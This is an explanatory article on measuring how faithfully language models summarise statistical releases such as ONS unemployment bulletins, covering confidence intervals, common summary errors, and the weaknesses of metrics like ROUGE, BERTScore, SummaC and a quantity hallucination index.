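# How faithfully language models summarise statistical reports, and how to measure it

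## What a summary of a statistical report must preserve

Statistical offices are public bodies that measure things like unemployment, prices and population. They publish new figures in reports called statistical releases, along with text, tables, and notes on method and quality. Many people never open a release and instead see its figures in a news story, a briefing, a social media post or, increasingly, a summary by a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A summary is faithful if it agrees with the document it summarises. A summary of a statistical release can be unfaithful even when it copies every number correctly, because it can still change what a number means.

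### What stands around a number

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) put the country's unemployment rate at 5.2% in its bulletin *Employment in the UK: March 2026*. This is a headline figure, one of the numbers that a release puts first and that most readers will repeat. It is a percentage of the economically active population aged 16 and over, not of the whole population. The economically active are people who have work and people who are looking for it and could start soon, so someone who gave up looking two months ago is left out of the calculation. The bulletin's employment rate (75.1%) and inactivity rate (20.7%) are percentages of everyone aged 16 to 64, which is why the three rates add up to 101%. The bulletin also gives a count of 1.869 million unemployed people and a Claimant Count of 1.692 million, which covers people who receive a benefit mainly because they are unemployed.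 Someone summarising in a hurry could describe any of these figures as "unemployment".

The period a rate covers matters as much. The 5.2% comes from interviews between November 2025 and January 2026. A month later the ONS published 4.9% for December to February, which shares two of its three months with the earlier period. A reader who had just the two rates would calculate a fall of 0.3 percentage points, but the ONS reported a fall of 0.2, because it compares each three-month period with the three months before it.

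Figures also change after publication. The Government Statistical Service's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (2018), guidance for the UK's government statisticians, distinguishes scheduled revisions, which add data that arrived too late for the first publication, from unscheduled corrections of errors. Either can leave a single quarter with several published rates. The version of a figure that an office published on a given date is called a vintage.

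A summary must also preserve the margin of error and any caveats, which are statements in the source that limit how a figure may be read. The ONS prints ±0.3 percentage points beside the 5.2%, and it labelled the whole set "official statistics in development" because of problems with survey response. Caveats can go out of date, just as figures can. According to the House of Commons Library, the UK parliament's research service, the ONS reported in August 2026 that the figures would go back to being "official statistics", with some volatility remaining.

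### An invented release

Real bulletins are long and their details shift every month, so the examples from here on use a short release from an imaginary office:

> *Invented example.* The unemployment rate was 4.2% in June to August (95% confidence interval: plus or minus 0.3 percentage points). In the previous quarter it was 4.0%, revised from 4.1%. The change from the previous quarter was 0.2 percentage points, plus or minus 0.4. Response to the survey was low, and people who did not answer may differ from those who did.

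A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages, so the step from 4.0% to 4.2% is 0.2 percentage points. As a share of the starting rate the same step is 5%, because 0.2 is a twentieth of 4.0. The 4.0% and the 4.1% are two vintages of one figure. Someone who takes the 4.1% from last quarter's release and does the subtraction again will get a change of 0.1 instead of 0.2. (A number like this, which somebody calculates from figures in the source, is a derived figure.)

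### Confidence intervals and significance

The office in the example surveyed a random sample, and a different random sample would have produced a somewhat different rate. The standard error measures how far such estimates tend to scatter around the true value. In the ONS guide to uncertainty in its surveys, the margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. Here the standard error is about 0.15 percentage points, which gives the margin of 0.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 3.9% to 4.5%. If the office drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, on average 19 in 20 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

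The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval containing the true value over many uses. Any particular interval either contains the true value or doesn't. Yet one sentence after explaining this correctly, the ONS guide says there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 3.9% and 4.5%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes this reading in a list of 25 misinterpretations. The difference probably does little harm to most newspaper readers, but it makes summaries harder to mark, because a model that copied the ONS sentence would be faithful to its source but wrong about statistics.

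The change from one quarter to the next is less certain than either rate, since both carry sampling error. HSE's *Sampling errors and confidence intervals*, a method note from Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds the two variances and takes the square root. If both quarters of the invented release have a margin of 0.3, the margin of the change is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.4. The interval for the change runs from −0.2 to +0.6, which includes zero, so the change is not statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true rate had not moved, sampling alone would produce a gap this large about one time in three. The formula assumes independent samples. In the real March bulletin, the margin of the quarterly change is only ±0.3, probably because many of the same households answer in both quarters.

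To tell whether the change between two rates is significant, a summariser needs the margin of error of the change itself, because the intervals of the two rates can overlap even when the change is significant. Greenland and colleagues give the example of the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although the difference between the estimates is significant.

"Not significant" does not mean "unchanged" either. The invented data are consistent with a rise of half a point, but also with a small fall. The Government Statistical Service suggests phrases like "broadly stable", which readers could easily take to mean that nothing happened. Its road safety example seems better. It reports 1,710 deaths, 5% fewer than the year before, and adds that the decrease is not statistically significant and that natural variation likely explains it. The guidance also rejects telling readers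 only to "exercise caution", since that doesn't explain what the numbers can support.

Trained readers also misinterpret p-values, statistical significance and confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of students, researchers and professionals. The review left out laypeople, who are unlikely to do better. In one study, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers rejected all six false statements about a confidence interval, though other researchers have criticised the test's wording. In another, 39% of Australian students read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw the outcome of a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. This difference is some reason to keep the interval in a summary rather than replace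 it with a statement of whether the result was significant.

Statistical offices do not always write as carefully as their own guidance asks. The March 2026 ONS bulletin gives quarterly changes with margins of error for seven measures, and all seven changes are smaller than their margins. Its main points still say unemployment "increased by 0.1 percentage points", where the margin is ±0.3. The ONS explains only near the end that sampling variability can usually account for quarterly changes. A summary that repeats "increased" matches the main points but leaves out the uncertainty shown in the table below them. Evaluators have to decide beforehand whether to mark summaries against the main points or the table.

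### Faithful, true, complete

Researchers on automatic summarisation have long distinguished agreement with the source from agreement with the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people examine summaries from several systems of the time and found substantial invented content in every system's output. The usual terms now are faithfulness, meaning alignment with a specific source, and factuality, meaning consistency with world knowledge (*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, 2026). Unfaithful content is called "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" if it adds to it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several overlapping schemes for classifying hallucinations and takes their number as a sign that the field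 is still working out its categories.

Suppose better data show years later that the invented country's true rate in June to August was 4.4%. A summary that gave the release's figure of 4.2% was still faithful, even though the figure was false. If a summary had given 4.4% instead, it would have been true only by luck, and it would still count as an unfaithful summary and an error here, because readers who cited the release for that figure wouldn't find it there. The 4.4% is a hallucinated figure, meaning one that is neither in the source nor correctly calculated from it.

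Completeness is a separate matter, and general tests of faithfulness can be gamed by leaving information out. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell and is told that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this reply, but the reply is useless, so the benchmark's scoring treats such replies as failures. In statistical summaries, omission can cause worse problems than vagueness. If a summary of the invented release left out the interval and the response warning, everything that remained would still be in the source, and the summary would pass a strict check for unsupported statements.

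The Government Statistical Service has a usable criterion for what a summary must keep: messages about quality that have "a profound impact on what can be drawn from the numbers". A margin of error twice as large as the reported change meets this criterion. So does a low response rate, at least when the statistical office warns about it. A note on how the office reweighted a series some years ago usually would not, unless the summary compares figures from before and after the change.

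All this assumes that the model has been given the release. A model asked for the unemployment rate without a document may recall a correct figure for another quarter or from an old vintage. If it searches the web, it may find the April bulletin when the question was about March. Cheng and colleagues test these abilities separately, and the rankings differ. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% when answering from a supplied document, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. The newer model led from memory, by 76.4% to 63.2%, and with web search, by 83.8% to 63.9%. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.8% with search and 36.2% with a supplied document. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the tests differ in difficulty, so the changes in ranking matter more than the scores. A model's record on factual questions is weak evidence of how well it summarises. Even the supplied-document test is only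 a partial guide to how well models summarise statistical releases, because its designers avoided prompts that need mathematical reasoning.

### Seven ways to get the release wrong

A sound summary of the invented release could read: "The unemployment rate was an estimated 4.2% in June to August, give or take 0.3 percentage points. That is 0.2 points above the previous quarter's revised 4.0%, a difference too small to show that unemployment really rose. Few people answered the survey, which makes the estimate less reliable." Each example below shows only the faulty sentence from a summary. The rest of the summary matches the sound version, except that if the fault is a missing interval or warning, the whole summary omits it.

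| Error | Faulty summary | What a reader would wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "The unemployment rate was 4.4% in June to August." | Unemployment is higher than the office estimated, and the gap to the previous quarter is twice its real size. |
| Wrong period | "The unemployment rate was 4.2% in March to May." | The figure describes the spring, and the office has published nothing yet on the summer. |
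| Percent for percentage points | "Unemployment rose 5%." | The rate jumped by five points, to about 9%. |
| Non-significant change told as a rise | "Unemployment rose by 0.2 percentage points over the summer." | The labour market has got worse. |
| Missing interval | "The unemployment rate was 4.2% in June to August." | The office knows the rate to a tenth of a point, and a survey that finds 4.0% contradicts it. |
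| Missing response warning | "The unemployment rate was 4.2%, plus or minus 0.3 points." | The 0.3 covers everything that could be off. |
| Added cause | "Unemployment was 4.2% because high interest rates led firms to cut jobs." | The office has investigated the cause and found it. |

The wrong value of 4.4% is hard to spot because it lies inside the confidence interval. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) notes that readers may not notice an invented quantity unless it is wildly off. In one of its examples, from a much older system, a news article about a volcanic eruption also mentions more than a dozen deaths in a 2014 eruption. The summary gave the new eruption a death toll of at least 11. The same kind of mistake is possible in every row of a statistical table where last quarter's rate is right beside this quarter's.

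The arithmetic in "rose 5%" is right, and the phrase misleads only because the figure that rose is itself a percentage. People make this kind of mistake too. In May 2026, Portfolio Adviser's *UK labour market loses momentum in first quarter* described a move from 4.9% to 5% as a "10 percentage-point increase", a hundred times the actual change. The same sentence placed the 4.9% "in February", when it covered December to February.

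A summary needs both the response warning and the interval because they cover different kinds of error. The interval covers sampling error, which comes from chance in who is sampled. The warning covers non-sampling error caused by people whom interviewers cannot reach or who refuse to take part. The ONS guide describes non-sampling error as usually very difficult to quantify. A summary that reports the ±0.3 correctly but omits the warning can therefore make the estimate look more reliable than the office thinks it is.

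A summariser can add a cause by treating a statistical breakdown as an explanation, and the report's own wording may seem to support it. The March ONS bulletin, for example, attributes the quarterly increase in the unemployment rate "largely" to people aged 18 to 24, using the words "largely because of". The phrase identifies the age group in which the total moved, not why those people were out of work.

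### The list beside a wider taxonomy

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, offer a much broader catalogue. They merged the categories of 34 earlier works and refined them on 700 real claims, charts and articles. Their catalogue has six dimensions: data, analysis, visual encoding, text, reasoning, and the reader's own biases. Most of the seven errors fit clearly into it. The wrong value and the wrong period are both "numeric inaccuracy", which they define to include a correct number with the wrong timeframe or population. Confusing percent with percentage points is an "ambiguous metric reference". Reporting a non-significant change as a rise is "overstated certainty", and adding a cause is a causal reasoning error.

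The two omissions fit the taxonomy less well. "Uncertainty omission" sits in the analysis dimension, where it means that an analyst failed to estimate uncertainty or account for it. In the invented release, the office did that work and the summariser left out the result. The taxonomy has an entry for intervals missing from a chart, but not for intervals missing from a sentence. For the lost response warning, the nearest match is "misrepresented source", which includes quoting a finding without its qualifying assumptions. Superseded vintages also lack their own entry, and the closest is "outdated data". These gaps are reasonable in a taxonomy of public argument, where the author often starts from raw data. The summariser of an official release starts from a document that already states the limits, and dropping them is a typical failure.

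In the study by Fu and colleagues, numeric inaccuracy is the most common problem, at 20.2% overall and 35.0% among the 300 claims from fact-checking sites. But the researchers chose those 300 because fact-checkers had rated them false or partly true, and they took another 200 items from websites known for disputing scientific or policy consensus. The percentages therefore describe mostly problematic texts written by people, and are not error rates for language models. The study also reports no formal measure of agreement between its coders. Outright numerical errors were less common in the items from the websites that dispute consensus, where the most common problem was selective reasoning, at 24.4%, often with valid figures. A checker that only compares numbers with the source would miss those cases.

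## Automatic metrics and their handling of numbers

It is impractical for people to read thousands of summaries every time a model changes, so most research on summarisation relies on automatic metrics, which are programs that score each summary. Some metrics compare the summary with a reference, which is a summary of the same document written by a person. Others compare it with the document itself. *References Matter* (2025) counted the reference-based metrics used in summarisation papers from recent conferences and found ROUGE in 79% of the papers and BERTScore in 44%.

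### ROUGE

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of metrics that measure how much a computer's summary overlaps with reference summaries written by people. ROUGE-1 counts single words. Recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary, and precision is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the reference. The usual combined score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words.

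Suppose the reference for the invented release is this sentence of 17 words: "The unemployment rate was an estimated 4.2% in June to August, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points." Three possible summaries get these F1 scores:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence with 4.4% in place of 4.2% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| The same sentence, ending at "August" | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| "Between June and August roughly 4.2% of the workforce had no job, give or take 0.3 points." | 0.41 | 0.00 |

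The summary with the wrong rate scores highest because 16 of its 17 words match. If the software splits numbers at the decimal point, 18 of 19 pieces match and the penalty is even smaller. The paraphrase has both figures right but shares only seven words, and no pair of neighbouring words, with the reference. ROUGE penalises the missing interval only because this reference happens to include it.

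ROUGE-1 also ignores word order, so it scores "from 4.0% to 4.2%" and "from 4.2% to 4.0%" the same. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) scrambled the words in summaries of long financial reports, and ROUGE-1 gave the scrambled and intact versions identical scores. ROUGE-2 did best on that test.

The reference can be wrong too. Zhao and colleagues used XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which each article's first sentence serves as the reference summary. About 55% of the examples contain a quantity, but fewer than 16% of the references in the test set have quantities that also appear in the rest of the article. A model that used only information from the text it was given would score lower on ROUGE for leaving out figures that weren't in that text.

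### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a metric meant to give credit for paraphrase. It splits the summary and the reference into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. The metric then compares every token in one text with every token in the other by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and keeps each token's highest score. Recall is the average of these scores over the reference's tokens, precision is the average over the summary's tokens, and the two combine into F1 as before.

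When one digit changes, the tokens around it still have near-perfect matches. If 16 of 17 tokens matched perfectly and the wrong figure had a similarity of only 0.5, the average would be 0.97. In practice the wrong figure probably scores above 0.5, since two different percentages in the same position are about as similar as two different tokens can be.

*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how similarity scores handle numbers in sentences from company filings, financial news and social media. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" has a similarity of 0.97 to the same sentence with 20%. A revenue increase of 4% also scores as more similar to an increase of 40% (0.976) than to one of 3.56% (0.964). The tokeniser splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", while 4 and 40 are single tokens that align with each other. A version of the network with extra training on financial text did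 no better.

The 0.97 is less alarming than it looks, because raw BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues recommend rescaling them against the average score of random sentence pairs. With a baseline of 0.85, for example, 0.97 would become 0.80. But rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't correct ranking errors. Within a single sentence, BERTScore ranked the numerically closest variant above the farthest in 92% of cases with random changes, and in 83% with finer changes such as an extra decimal. When Huang and colleagues compared the size of errors across different sentences, accuracy on the finer changes was 48%, about the same as chance.

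Even a perfect result on these tests would not make BERTScore a good check on statistical summaries. To do well on the tests, a metric must give a wrong number a higher score the closer it is to the right one. That is reasonable for revenue, but small errors, such as 4.4% for 4.2%, are the hard ones for readers to spot, and such a metric penalises them least.

BERTScore has an optional setting that gives more weight to rare tokens, but in a test set of statistical summaries it could easily give numbers less weight. The setting bases its weights on how rare tokens are in the test set's references, and nearly all of these contain digits and a percent sign.

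### Entailment metrics: SummaC and AlignScore

An entailment metric uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It compares the summary with its source instead of a reference summary, which is much closer to what faithfulness means.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, found that such models fail when they receive a whole document at once. In their example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document supported a summary whose last sentence had no support at all. SummaC instead pairs every source sentence with every summary sentence and gets an entailment score for each pair. In the simpler of its two versions, each summary sentence keeps its best score, and the mean of these is the score of the summary. For the example the best scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which gives 0.67. (The other version learns how to combine all the scores for a sentence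 instead of keeping the best.)

AlignScore has almost the same structure. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) gives a formula that takes each summary piece's best alignment score with any chunk of the source, then averages these scores. The main difference is the model that judges each pair, which AlignScore's developers trained on a wider range of tasks.

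If the underlying model detects that 4.4% contradicts 4.2%, the sentence with the changed digit scores near zero and the summary's score falls visibly, as in the example. If the model misses the change because the two sentences are nearly identical, the summary's score hardly moves. SummaC's trained version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of labelled summaries, where guessing would give 50%, but that figure covers all kinds of errors, including wrong names and reversed meanings.

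Scoring a summary sentence by its best match in the source can also draw support from the wrong sentence. For example, "Unemployment was 4.0%" finds some support in the sentence about the previous quarter. Because SummaC compares sentences in pairs, it can give a low score to a correct statement that draws on two source sentences, such as one that gives both the 0.2-point change and the revised 4.0%. AlignScore may avoid this if its chunks are long enough to contain both source sentences.

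Averaging also dilutes errors. Adding a sentence copied from the source, with a score of 0.99, to the three-sentence summary above raises the average from 0.67 to 0.75, although the bad sentence is still there. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found this in practice in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*. They took summaries with known errors and compared the effect of having a human correct the error with that of adding a random source sentence. For most of the metrics they tested, including SummaC and AlignScore, the added sentence often raised the score at least as much as the correction did. Harmless rewording also moved some scores more than real corrections did.

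Omissions cost nothing under either metric, since both score only the sentences that are in the summary.

Automatic metrics are less reliable on long documents. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) rewrote summaries of stories, court judgments and computer science papers without changing their meaning, and the scores from all six metrics they tested changed to some degree. The metrics were also less reliable on claims that resemble many parts of the source. A labour market bulletin is full of such claims because it repeats almost the same sentence for each age group, region and quarter.

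Some evidence favours entailment metrics. In *ReEvalMed* (2025), a study of medical reports, AlignScore penalised clinically significant errors more heavily than any other metric tested, while BERTScore penalised neither rewording nor these errors heavily. The errors included inaccuracies, fabrications and omissions, so the result is only weak evidence about how the metrics handle digits. It is still a reason to prefer an entailment metric to ROUGE or BERTScore when choosing among existing general metrics.

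### An early check on quantities

A more direct approach is to pull out the numbers and check each one. Zhao and colleagues did this in 2020 with their system HERMAN. Summarisers of that period produced several candidate summaries and output the most probable one. HERMAN instead re-ranked the candidates by how well the article supported their quantities.

To train the network, they used reference summaries as correct examples. They made incorrect ones by replacing a quantity with another of the same type from the same article, such as one date with another or one percentage with another. This error is much like giving last quarter's rate for this quarter's. The trained network distinguished correct from incorrect summaries about 80% of the time. Some of its training labels must have been wrong, because many of the reference summaries contained quantities that were not in their articles.

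The evidence that re-ranking helped is thin. Three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring the re-ranked summary in 12 and the original in 7. Nineteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 36% of the time.

A number can appear in the source and still be wrong in the summary, as one of the pairs shows. The article said that a tax on insurance would rise from 6% to 9.5%. All three volunteers preferred a summary in which premiums rise "by 9.5%" to one in which they rise "by 9%". Both summaries are wrong, because the tax rate rises by 3.5 percentage points.

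### The Quantity Hallucination Index

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, published a new metric for quantities in September 2026. The Quantity Hallucination Index (QHI) is one of three parts of their Composite Hallucination Index (CHI), whose other parts cover names and relations. The program collects quantities from the source, the reference and the summary, using text patterns and a tagger that recognises dates, percentages, sums of money and the like. It attaches a nearby noun phrase to each quantity as a label. Two quantities then match if any one of four rules applies:

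- **Exact:** the values are equal once the format is the same, as with 2,500 and 2.5K.
- **Epsilon:** the values are within 5% of each other.
- **Derived:** the value follows by arithmetic from source figures, as when a summary adds two quarters to get a half-year.
- **Temporal:** two dates are the same once a phrase like "last Tuesday" becomes a calendar date.

The 5% tolerance is meant to allow for rounding. For an unemployment rate of 4.2%, it accepts anything from 3.99% to 4.41%. This range includes the wrong value of 4.4%, an error of 0.2 percentage points, which is as large as the whole quarterly change in the invented release. It also includes 4.0% and 4.1%, so a summary can report the previous quarter's rate, in either vintage, as the current one and still pass. For the real UK count of 1.869 million unemployed people, the tolerance is about 93,000 people in each direction.

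A better rule for official figures would accept a number only if the source figure rounds to it at the precision the summary uses. "About 2.5 million" would still pass for 2,487,000, the example Katwe and colleagues give for their tolerance. For a source figure of 4.2%, "about 4%" would pass but "4.4%" would fail.

The derived rule may also accept too much. If it allows any sum of source figures, 4.4 counts as derived because it equals 4.2 plus 0.2. "Unemployment rose 5%" passes too, since 0.2 is 5% of 4.0. The labels could catch some of these mistakes, but the program uses them only to choose between several matching numbers. If a release gives wage growth of 4.2% and no other figure close to that, the program will still match the 4.2% in a summary that calls it the unemployment rate.

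### The formula on a small example

After matching, QHI counts the quantities in the source (S), the reference (R) and the generated summary (G). It also counts the quantities shared by each pair (SR, RG and SG) and by all three (SRG). Katwe and colleagues calculate five factors, two of which should be high in a good summary and three of which should be low.

In this example, the source contains 10 figures and the reference summary uses 4 of them. The "perfect" summary below contains the same 4 figures as the reference. The other summary contains 3 of them and one made-up figure.

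| Factor | Formula | Perfect | One invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractiveness (good) | 3 × SRG / (S + R + G) | 12/18 = 0.67 | 9/18 = 0.50 |
| Positive hallucination (good) | 2 × RG / (R + G) | 8/8 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Over-focus (bad) | 2 × SG / (S + G) | 8/14 = 0.57 | 6/14 = 0.43 |
| Negative hallucination (bad) | (G − RG − SG + SRG) / G | 0/4 = 0.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Lost focus (bad) | (R − SR + SRG) / (R + G) | 4/8 = 0.50 | 3/8 = 0.38 |

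The index raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each factor, adds up the results for the good factors, and divides by the sum for all five. The perfect summary scores (1.95 + 2.72) / (1.95 + 2.72 + 1.77 + 1.00 + 1.65), or 0.51. A summary with one of its four figures invented scores (1.65 + 2.12) / (1.65 + 2.12 + 1.54 + 1.28 + 1.45), or 0.47. The invented figure lowers the score by less than 0.05 on a scale that supposedly runs from 0 to 1. A summary with all four figures invented scores 0.30.

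The perfect summary scores so low because two of the bad factors don't measure what their names suggest. Katwe and colleagues describe lost focus as content that is in the reference but missing from the summary. The perfect summary is missing nothing, yet the formula gives it a lost focus of 0.50. The value falls to 0 when the summary drops every reference figure and invents four others. Over-focus should count only source figures that are in the summary but not in the reference, but the formula counts all source figures in the summary.

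QHI's dependence on the reference is an even more serious problem. A summary with four correct figures from the source, none of which appear in the reference, scores 0.35. A summary with three invented figures and one correct figure that the reference also uses scores 0.36. Repeating a figure that is in the reference but not in the source improves the score, because the formula treats the overlap as "positive hallucination". In a summary of official statistics, that figure would be a hallucination like any other.

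The QHI formula cannot give a value above 0.64, because every factor lies between 0 and 1, but one of the paper's case studies reports a QHI of 0.95. Either the software uses a different formula or the case study's numbers are only illustrative, and anyone who wants to use the index would need to find out which.

### What the validation covers

Katwe and colleagues' main result is a correlation of 0.66 between CHI and human ratings. It comes from SummEval, a collection of summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. The systems include BART, T5 and other models that predate today's chatbots. Katwe and colleagues averaged the CHI scores and the human ratings for each system, then compared the two rankings. With only 16 systems, the 95% confidence interval around 0.66 runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.87, and ROUGE-2's correlation of 0.55 falls well within it.

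The human rating in that comparison is an average of four qualities: consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. Only consistency corresponds to faithfulness, and CHI's correlation with it is 0.25. QHI by itself has a correlation of 0.39 with the average and 0.07 with consistency. For individual summaries, its correlation with consistency is only 0.08, partly because 81.6% of the summaries received the top mark for consistency, which leaves little variation to predict. But MiniCheck, an entailment metric, reached 0.38 on the same summaries.

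Katwe and colleagues also test QHI against human ratings of numerical faithfulness specifically. The results for QHI are identical to those from the general ratings. The paper says in one place that three annotators rated numerical faithfulness and in another that the work collected no new human data. In the same test, AlignScore has a correlation of −0.12 on sentences with numbers. That would be a striking failure if the ratings were sound, but the doubts about them make the result hard to rely on.

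A further set of 800 documents includes 200 "financial" texts, which are CNN and Daily Mail news articles selected by a keyword filter, with about 11 quantities each. The summaries came from older models, simple extraction and deliberate corruption. The validation therefore leaves out company accounts, statistical tables and summaries by recent large models. It also doesn't compare the 5% tolerance with a stricter one, or report how often the index misses a single wrong figure in an otherwise correct summary, which is what a statistical office would most want to know.

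### Summaries by newer models

ROUGE and BERTScore do not reliably distinguish newer models by faithfulness. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) compared small Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. From 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, a separate faithfulness score rose from 0.72 to 0.81, while ROUGE-1 and BERTScore each rose by 0.01. From 3 to 7 billion, faithfulness rose from 0.91 to 0.95 and the other two scores did not change. All three improved between 1.5 and 3 billion, so the older metrics do reflect some differences.

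Differences this small are also lost in the variation between runs. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model summarise one news article 100 times with the same prompt and settings, and the BERTScores ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. An evaluator who compares two models on BERTScore using one summary per release may mostly be measuring random variation.

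Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, asked 20 volunteers, including researchers and nurses, to choose between summaries that Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote to answer the volunteers' own questions. Traditional metrics agreed poorly with their choices, and so did model judges (language models that grade other models' output). In a separate test, ROUGE gave summaries with sentences left out higher scores than complete ones. That result is puzzling, because when a summary consists of sentences from the reference, adding more of them can only raise recall. The explanation may be which text served as the reference.

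*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of larger models' summaries with human-written ones. It covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, all of which now have successors, and documents ranging from novels to EU law. Human annotators, who did not know which summaries came from models, ranked the human-written one above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The human-written summaries did better on faithfulness and informativeness, but some of the models did better on coherence.

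Liu and colleagues write that ROUGE and BERTScore agree less well with human judgement on the output of large language models, and that subtle "quantity shifts" remain hard to detect. They base both statements on earlier research, not their own experiments. The statements seem plausible given how the metrics work, but no study in this group has changed single figures in recent large models' summaries of statistical releases and recorded which metrics detect the change.

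Their results also bear on the use of human summaries as references. On popular science articles, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the check allowed only information from the source, but recovered when it also allowed outside knowledge, because the writers had added background. Such background may help readers of science news, but a reference for a statistical release would have to contain only information from the release. Otherwise, a metric like ROUGE would give a faithful model a lower score for leaving out the additions.

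## Human annotators and model judges as error counters

Automatic metrics return scores, but a statistical office deciding whether to publish model-written summaries needs a count of the wrong figures. Human annotators or model judges can count them. Model judges cost less but make mistakes of their own.

Human annotators and model judges follow the same steps. They split the summary into units (sentences, single claims or figures), compare each unit with the source, and give every error a type and usually a severity. The evaluator then divides the number of errors by a total, such as the number of figures, sentences or summaries. Suppose the sound summary of the invented release had 4.4% in place of 4.2%. It has four figures, excluding dates, and three sentences, so this error makes 25% of its figures and 33% of its sentences wrong. If the unit is the whole summary, the error rate is 100%.

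Counting errors over finer units usually gives lower error rates. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) used a model to split 4,903 sentences from dialogue summaries into single claims, and got an average of 4.7 claims per sentence. If a sentence with an error usually contains one wrong claim, the error rate per claim will be just over a fifth of the rate per sentence. A model can also lower its error rate per figure by adding figures that are easy to get right, such as the publication date.

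Omissions need a different denominator, because the error rate per figure covers only the figures that appear in the summary. To count missing confidence intervals and caveats, an evaluator has to list the ones that a summary of the release should keep, preferably before anyone reads the summaries, and report the share that is missing.

### From sentences to summaries

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The lowest is a share of sentences, from a clinical study that the next section describes. Someone who relies on a whole summary needs to know how likely it is to contain at least one error. If each sentence is wrong with probability p, and errors are independent, all n sentences are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

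P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sentence has a probability p = 0.0147 of containing an error, and errors are independent, the chance that a 20-sentence summary contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. A developer could advertise this result as "98.5% of sentences correct", and a critic could say that about a quarter of the summaries contain an error.

Independence often fails, because errors cluster. A confusing table can cause several errors in one summary, and one error can lead to another. For example, a model that misreads the current rate as 4.4% may then calculate a wrong change of 0.4 points. At an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, a hundred summaries of 20 sentences contain about 29 bad sentences. If each is in a different summary, 29 summaries are faulty, but if they come in threes, only about 10 are. The formula is useful when a study publishes only a rate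 per sentence, but an evaluator who has the annotations can count the faulty summaries directly.

### When a check finds no errors

The true error rate can be above zero even when a check finds no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. When no errors are found, the limit is about 3% after checking 100 figures and about 1% after checking 300.

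If the 300 figures come from 30 summaries and errors tend to cluster within summaries, checking them is equivalent to fewer than 300 independent checks. In the worst case it is equivalent to 30, and the limit is about 10%.

### Labels for whole summaries

In many test collections, annotators label each summary as a whole, either faithful or unfaithful, without splitting it. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou suspected that annotators pass summaries that are mostly right. They had five open models judge every sentence of 22,224 summaries from four collections, then combined the verdicts for each summary by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum is 0 if any sentence is unfaithful. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence scores 0.67. If annotators followed the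 strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five judges on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two. The judges' mistakes could produce this pattern, since a single false alarm lowers the minimum to 0. The team therefore had an annotator label 100 summaries sentence by sentence and measured how often each judge disagreed with the labels. The largest judge, Qwen3-32B, was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 16% to 29%, and the other three on 13% to 24%.

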